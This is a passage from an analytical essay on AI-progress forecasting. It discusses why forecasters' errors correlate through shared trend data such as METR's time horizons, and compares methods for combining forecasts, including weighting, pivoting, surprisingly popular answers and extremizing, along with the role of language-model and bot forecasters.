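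Some of the scenario's other predictions were too low, and one was too early. It predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. It predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, but Anthropic was already earning at a rate of about $65 billion, according to Todd. A leading company did reach a valuation of $500 billion, but four months later than the scenario predicted.

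Progress on SWE-bench Verified was also slower than the scenario had assumed, with a best score of 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%. The AI Digest's respondents had overestimated scores on the same benchmark. Some argued that companies were training models to do well on the benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly in the middle of an S-shaped curve. This is a modest example of forecasters who expect rapid progress making the same optimistic error. The AI Digest's respondents made it before METR's chart existed.

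The scenario could run ahead of events even if its authors' median forecasts were not too early. It described the course they considered most likely, and Todd notes that their most likely date was earlier than their median. A forecaster who thinks long delays are possible can have a median years later than the most likely date.

Todd found that company leaders also predicted developments too early, but only slightly. Developments they expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen. Some predictions were further off. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk's view in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass any individual human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which it did not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and that period has not ended. Leaders have information that outsiders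 lack and a commercial reason to sound confident, so their errors are weak evidence about the effect of public trend lines.

### Shared caution or a shared extrapolation

Shared caution explains the large groups' errors better than reliance on METR's chart. Superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress in 2022, before the chart existed, and AI researchers did the same in 2024. The panel later forecast slower growth in METR's own measurement than the chart implied. People who extended existing trends, including many of the AI Digest's respondents, generally did better. Those who used METR's trend erred in both directions. *AI 2027* was somewhat too fast overall, while Cotra and Todd were too slow on several measures because they gave the older trend too much weight.

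Shared extrapolation still contributed to the correlated errors. The AI Digest's respondents assumed similar growth in revenue, and forecasters who compromised between METR's old and new rates made similar errors in 2025 and early 2026. For the forecasters who compromised, caution and shared extrapolation are hard to separate, because only half believing the new rate meant both being cautious and relying on the same series.

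Caution can correlate forecasters' errors just as much as extrapolating the same chart can. The average of the panel's FrontierMath forecasts would have been far too low even if no panelist had ever looked at METR's data. A commenter on Greenblatt's August 2025 post worried that everyone was relying too heavily on METR's time horizons, which were only one data set. The panel's record suggests that ignoring the time horizons did not make forecasters' errors independent.

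Nearly all the known outcomes come from one period of unusually fast progress, which limits how much anyone can learn from them. If progress had slowed sharply in 2025, the panel's caution would have looked wise, and the people who extended the recent trend would all have overestimated progress. The same forecasts would then seem to be evidence that relying on a shared trend line was the main danger.

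Telling the explanations apart would require many forecasts from the same people, a record of the inputs each person used, and outcomes from periods of both fast and slow progress. The panel has begun to collect the forecasts and reasons, but it needs more outcomes. With ten unrelated questions, a measured correlation of 0.6 between two people's errors would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.9. Related questions would leave even more doubt. An experiment could help sooner. The organisers could show METR's chart to a random half of the panel and compare the two halves' forecasts. This would show how much the chart changes people's answers, but not yet whether it makes them more accurate about milestones still years away.

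## How to forecast and combine forecasts when the inputs are shared

If too many forecasters use the same chart, some of them could switch to another method. Whether that improves the group's combined forecast depends on how much less accurate the new method is and how strongly its errors correlate with the old method's.

### How good a different forecast must be

Suppose two unbiased forecasts of the same date have errors with standard deviations a and b, where a is smaller, and the errors have a correlation of r. If the weaker forecast gets a weight of w and the better one gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

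(1 − w)²a² + w²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab

which is smallest when

w = (a² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab)

The weaker forecast should therefore get a positive weight only if r < a/b. The table applies this to forecasts with typical errors of 10 and 15 months, and sets the weaker forecast's weight to zero where the formula makes w negative.

| Correlation | Best weight for the weaker forecast | Error with that weight | Error of the simple average |
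|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 8.3 months | 9.0 months |
| 0.3 | 23% | 9.3 months | 10.2 months |
| 0.6 | 7% | 10.0 months | 11.2 months |
| 0.9 | none | 10.0 months | 12.2 months |

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives the weaker forecast a weight of −64%. The two forecasts' errors are then mostly shared but larger in the weaker one, so giving it a negative weight cancels some of the shared error and should reduce the typical error to 8.8 months. If the true correlation were 0.3, the same weights would produce a typical error of 16 months, worse than either forecast alone.

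The correlation is rarely known, and for AI milestones there are too few outcomes to estimate it well. This is one reason simple averages often remain in use. Peker, in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, calls simple averaging hard to beat and cites research going back to 1989. In the example, the simple average beats the better forecast only if the correlation is below 0.25. But a reader who can't tell which forecast is better and picks one at random has a typical error of 12.7 months. The average has a smaller typical error than that at any correlation.

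Readers who know which forecasters share an input can roughly correct for it. Suppose nine forecasters use METR's chart and a tenth does not. Each has a typical error of 10 months. The errors of the nine have a correlation of 0.9 with one another and are uncorrelated with the tenth's. The simple average of all ten forecasts has a typical error of 8.6 months. Averaging the nine first, and then averaging the result with the tenth forecast, reduces it to 6.9 months. But if the tenth forecaster's typical error is 15 months, the two-step average is slightly worse than the simple one, with an error of 8.9 months instead of 8.7. Giving the tenth forecaster half the weight makes sense only if that forecaster is nearly as accurate as the group.

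### When people choose their own evidence

In *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, Atwell and Twyman (2023) tested whether a crowd loses accuracy when its members can choose what to look at. In December 2021, they asked roughly 950 Americans to predict the annual inflation rate for November, a day or two before the government published it, and paid a bonus for accurate answers. They prepared three aids: a chart that used a statistical model to extend the past four years of inflation and pointed to about 7%, a Federal Reserve summary of economic conditions, and recent price trends for food, energy and other goods. Some participants saw no aid, some saw one that the researchers assigned at random, and the rest chose for themselves.

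The true figure was 6.8%.

| Group | Average forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 5.1% | 1.7 points too low |
| One aid, assigned at random | 8.7% | 1.9 points too high |
| One aid, chosen by the participant | 8.0% | 1.2 points too high |
| One or more aids, chosen by the participant | 7.8% | 1.0 point too high |

Atwell and Twyman use the term metawisdom for the improvement when people choose their aids instead of being assigned them at random. Of the 290 people who could choose only one aid, 163 picked the chart that extended the trend and 51 picked the Federal Reserve's summary, although the summary's readers came closest to the truth on average. So the improvement did not come from people favoring the best aid. People who chose the chart had an average squared error about a third as large as that of people who had to use it, perhaps because they understood such charts better.

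Atwell and Twyman credit the improvement to people making different errors when they use different aids. The inflation results only partly support this. The people who chose the trend chart gave an average of 7.5%. Adding those who chose the Federal Reserve's summary, who tended to guess too low, brings the average down to 7.3%, which is closer to the truth. Adding the 76 people who chose the price trends raises it to 8.0%, which is less accurate than the chart users' average.

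A second experiment had the opposite result. About 1,300 people estimated the number of candies in a bowl that held 488. Participants who each chose one aid averaged 527. The 44 of them who chose the least accurate aid, a picture with a ruler for scale, averaged only 311, but their low guesses offset other people's high ones. Without them, the group's average would have been 553. A poor source can therefore help or harm an average, depending on which way its users err, and nobody knows that in advance.

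Most participants in the inflation experiment chose a trend line that someone else had extended, as many AI forecasters do. The line happened to be nearly right. The experiment covered only one month's inflation, so it can't show how the same crowd would have done if prices had suddenly stopped rising. It does suggest that organisers should offer forecasters several good sources and let them choose, since forcing people away from a chart they understand may only make them less accurate.

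### Correcting an average for shared information

Palley and Soll's *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019) proposes a way to correct an average without knowing anyone's past record. Each person gives their own estimate and guesses the average estimate of everyone else. The gap between the average estimate and the average guess shows which way people's private evidence points.

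Suppose public evidence, such as METR's chart, suggests that a milestone is 24 months away, when it is really 40. Some forecasters also have private evidence that is right on average. If private evidence gets a quarter of the total weight in the group's average, the group's average estimate is 28 months. The forecasters with private evidence expect other people to rely more on the public figure, so they guess a lower average for the others. In Palley and Soll's model, the average of these guesses would be 25 months. If f is the average estimate, g is the average guess about others, and q is the weight of private evidence, then in a large group

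best estimate = f + (f − g) / q

With q at one quarter, this gives 28 + 4 × 3 = 40 months. In practice, nobody knows q. Palley and Soll's cautious version, the minimal pivot, adds the gap only once, which gives 31 months. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) adds it twice, which gives 34. Rilling proved that, under the model's assumptions and for any q, adding the gap up to twice never makes a large crowd's expected squared error greater than that of the simple average, but adding it more than twice can.

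Rilling tested the double correction on twelve existing datasets, including guesses about calories, grocery prices, biased coins and basketball games. It beat the simple average in all twelve, though two of the differences were not statistically significant, and it beat every other method in eight. It was unreliable in crowds of about five. It also helped less when the informed people all had the same extra information, which breaks an assumption of the proof. In one such coin experiment, the typical error fell by 8%, compared with 27% in a similar experiment where the informed people had each seen different flips.

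That weaker case resembles AI forecasting, where the best-informed people often read the same report or talk to the same engineers. The correction also disappears if nobody has private evidence, because everyone answers 24 months and expects everyone else to do the same, so there is no gap to add. Publishing the forecasts shrinks the gap even if forecasters do have private evidence, because anyone who has just read the others' dates can state their average exactly. The method would suit a panel of several hundred people who answer before seeing one another's forecasts, but not six colleagues who comment on each other's drafts. It also can't correct for a trend break that nobody has evidence of yet.

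### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) develops a similar idea for questions with a fixed set of answers. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The researcher then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it is not the most popular.

Suppose a researcher asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% of people say yes. They expect 80% of the crowd to agree with them. The other 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many people make this mistake, so they expect 70% to say yes. On average, people predict that about 77% will say yes. Only 65% do, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular.

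The method works on a single question and needs no track record, so it is attractive for AI milestones that will happen only once. It relies on some people having evidence that others lack. Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that some evidence is widely known and some is concentrated in small groups. Before METR's November report, for instance, Anthropic's staff could see internal data on the company's progress that outsiders could not. If a panel had included enough of these staff, an early date for automated research might have been surprisingly popular.

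It might also have been surprisingly popular if the staff were too optimistic. People with an unusual belief often know that most others disagree, while the majority may underestimate how many people hold it. The method assumes that people differ in their evidence but broadly agree on what that evidence implies. AI forecasters often disagree about the implications, such as how much can be inferred from a longer time horizon about research that requires judgment. The surprisingly popular date for a distant milestone is therefore useful evidence, but weaker than a surprisingly popular answer about a state capital.

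### Pushing an average towards certainty

If forecasters have separate evidence, an average of their probabilities is too cautious, as when three people who each say 80% should together imply 98%. Extremizing corrects for this by raising the odds to a power k:

new odds = (average odds)^k

A k of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and larger values push it towards 0% or 100%. Under the same assumptions as the earlier example, where the forecasters start from even odds, the right value of k is the effective number of independent forecasts. Suppose ten forecasters each give a 70% chance, or odds of 7 to 3. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, k is about 1.6 and the result is 79%. Someone who used a k of 2.5 because it had worked on questions where people's evidence overlapped less would get 89%.

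Extremizing can push a forecast in the wrong direction when the starting probability is not 50%. Suppose three forecasters begin with a 10% chance that a milestone will arrive by some year, and each finds separate evidence that raises it to 30%. Combining all their evidence gives 86%. Cubing their average odds gives 7%, because cubing lowers any probability below 50%, even one that the evidence had raised.

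To extremize well, an analyst needs a sensible starting probability and a value of k estimated from many similar questions with known answers. Neither is available for distant AI milestones, where much of the evidence is shared and starting probabilities are in dispute. It is also unclear how to extremize forecasts of dates. The natural equivalent would be to narrow the group's distribution around its median, but that would make the forecast more confident without new evidence about the trend. For these milestones, it is usually safer not to extremize the average.

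### What forecasters can report

No formula can recover information that forecasters leave out. A useful forecast includes the data series and its version, the starting level, the growth rate and the threshold. It also lists the people whose opinions changed the forecaster's answer, along with the answer before that change. With these details, readers could have identified and recalculated the forecasts affected by METR's March 2026 correction to its fitting procedure, without waiting for each forecaster to publish an update.

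Forecasts that depend explicitly on the trend are also easier to combine. Suppose two forecasters both expect a milestone in about 38 months. One thinks it is eight doublings of the time horizon away, and gives a 60% chance that each doubling will keep taking four months, a 30% chance that doublings will slow to seven months, and a 10% chance they will speed up to three. The other is certain of the four-month rate but thinks the milestone is nine and a half doublings away.

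| Doubling time from now on | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24 months | 28.5 months |
| 4 months | 32 months | 38 months |
| 7 months | 56 months | 66.5 months |

Their agreement on 38 months is a coincidence, because they disagree about both how far away the milestone is and whether the trend will last. With the full table, an analyst can average their dates within each row, which partly cancels their individual errors, and estimate each row's probability separately. If the trend then slows, readers can turn to the bottom row. The row probabilities may still contain a shared error, but people can at least see those probabilities and dispute them.

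The condition in a conditional forecast should include its cause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) uses an election to show why. A forecast of the economy if the Democrats win does not isolate their effect on it, since a bad economy might be the reason they win. Similarly, growth in time horizons could slow because companies can't get enough chips or because METR has run out of hard tasks. Of these, only a chip shortage would be a strong reason to expect all AI research to slow down. It is better to ask what happens if the trend slows because companies buy half as many chips as planned.

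### Widening the interval

An interval for a combined forecast should account for the forecasters' shared error by adding its variance to the variance of their averaged individual errors. Suppose ten forecasters forecast the date of a milestone eight doublings away, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of five months. Ignoring the shared error gives a 90% interval of about 2.6 months on either side of the average. If their common doubling time is typically wrong by one month, the shared error over eight doublings has a standard deviation of eight months, and the interval widens to 13 months on either side.

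An analyst can estimate the shared error by recalculating all the dates with other plausible doubling times and other curves that fit the past data, or by checking how far off similar averages have been. Both methods are rough, but an analyst who leaves out the shared error assumes it is zero.

Analysts should avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. If each forecaster gives a probability distribution that allows for a break in the trend, the average of those distributions also allows for one. Analysts then need to add more uncertainty only if the forecasters were overconfident about the trend. An interval calculated from the spread of ten median dates leaves out the uncertainty about a break, even if every forecaster included it.

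### Looking outside the shared series

Evidence from outside the shared series can be useful even if it is much less precise. If one method has a typical error of 24 months, another has a typical error of 10 months, and their errors are unrelated, the weaker method should get a weight of about 15%, which reduces the combined error to 9.2 months. But if the correlation between their errors is above 0.42, the weaker method should get no weight. The three methods that agreed in August 2026 relied on one projection of effective compute, so a far less precise method that used the same projection should probably have been given no weight.

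Better candidates include records of how much work AI agents finish inside companies, and measurements in fields where no program can grade the results. They may be most useful for testing the shared growth rate. If agents' success on real research stopped rising while their time horizons kept doubling, a forecaster would have good reason to change the rate rather than just average in another date.

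### Language models as a common source

Forecasters increasingly share another input because they can consult the same few language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the effective-number formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some models' training data may have included the answers, but removing the questions where this seemed likely left the correlation almost unchanged.

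Spiro concludes that the models share the same failure modes and act like a single oracle with some noise. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know only that 30% of questions resolve as "yes", and each answers 30% plus or minus an unrelated random amount, typically 15 points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.9, even though their forecasts have only the base rate in common. Spiro reports that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but takes those figures from earlier work and not from the same questions. The high correlation between the models does mean that averaging the three would help little, but it isn't enough to determine how much comes from similar training data and how much from events that surprised all of them.

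Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for this Spiro found no significant sign of influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with forecasts from February 2023 or soon after, and the answers came from models such as GPT-4o that did not yet exist. People could not have copied those answers, so we can learn little from the study about how much models influence forecasters today.

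Forecasters now have more reason to rely on AI systems. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were probably as accurate as top human forecasters on its benchmark. Many of these systems have more in common than their names suggest. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that an AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides its research. Two companies can therefore sell different forecasters built on the same model.

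AI forecasters can also share an input by copying it. ForecastBench gives them the current prediction market price on some of its questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 forecasters scored worse than the price they were given, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. Averaging the market price with several of these forecasts may count the price several times. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises the same concern about copying, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so competes with these systems.

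### Weak forecasters and correlated forecasters

A larger team of AI forecasters, or bots, can score worse than a smaller one. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in Metaculus's bot tournaments, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against ten professional human forecasters, where zero means equal performance. The difference was far from statistically significant. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

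Correlated errors alone can't cause the fall. If all the bots were equally accurate and equally correlated, adding more of them would stop helping but would not make the average worse. Low accuracy alone need not cause it either, because unrelated errors cancel even when they are large. The next table gives the typical error of a team's average under different assumptions. The ten best bots have a typical error of 10 points, and the less accurate bots have a typical error of 15.

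| Assumption about the bots | Ten best | All 274 |
|---|---|---|
| The other 264 are less accurate, and errors are unrelated | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| All are equally accurate, with a correlation of 0.6 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| The other 264 are less accurate, with a correlation of 0.6 | 8.0 | 11.5 |

In this example, the larger team does worse only when the extra bots are both less accurate and correlated. A bias shared by the weaker bots would have a similar effect. Metaculus saw the same pattern in its spring tournament, where teams of two to ten bots did about equally well and larger teams did worse. It linked the decline to the lower skill of the added bots. Metaculus combines yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, which a few absurd answers would barely move, so many of the weaker bots must have been wrong in the same direction on those questions.

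A cleaner test would compare teams of equally accurate bots, with some teams built on one model and one news service and others on several. Some developers already try to reduce correlated errors within a single bot. The best open-source entry in the spring tournament, which came 11th, combined several companies' models and included xAI's Grok because its errors were less correlated with the other models' errors. We can't tell from one bot's rank whether this helped.

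Bots are a doubtful source of independent evidence about AI progress in particular. Alexander reports that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it solved one by September. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute also found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones, and its researchers told Alexander they expect the gap to close gradually. They are now studying the problem with a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what would have happened.

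A forecaster who asks a model when AI will automate research may get an answer shaped by much the same caution that made human panels' forecasts too slow. If forecasters write down a forecast before consulting the model and report it alongside their revised one, readers can see how much the model changed the answer and avoid counting the model's forecast once for every person who asked it.
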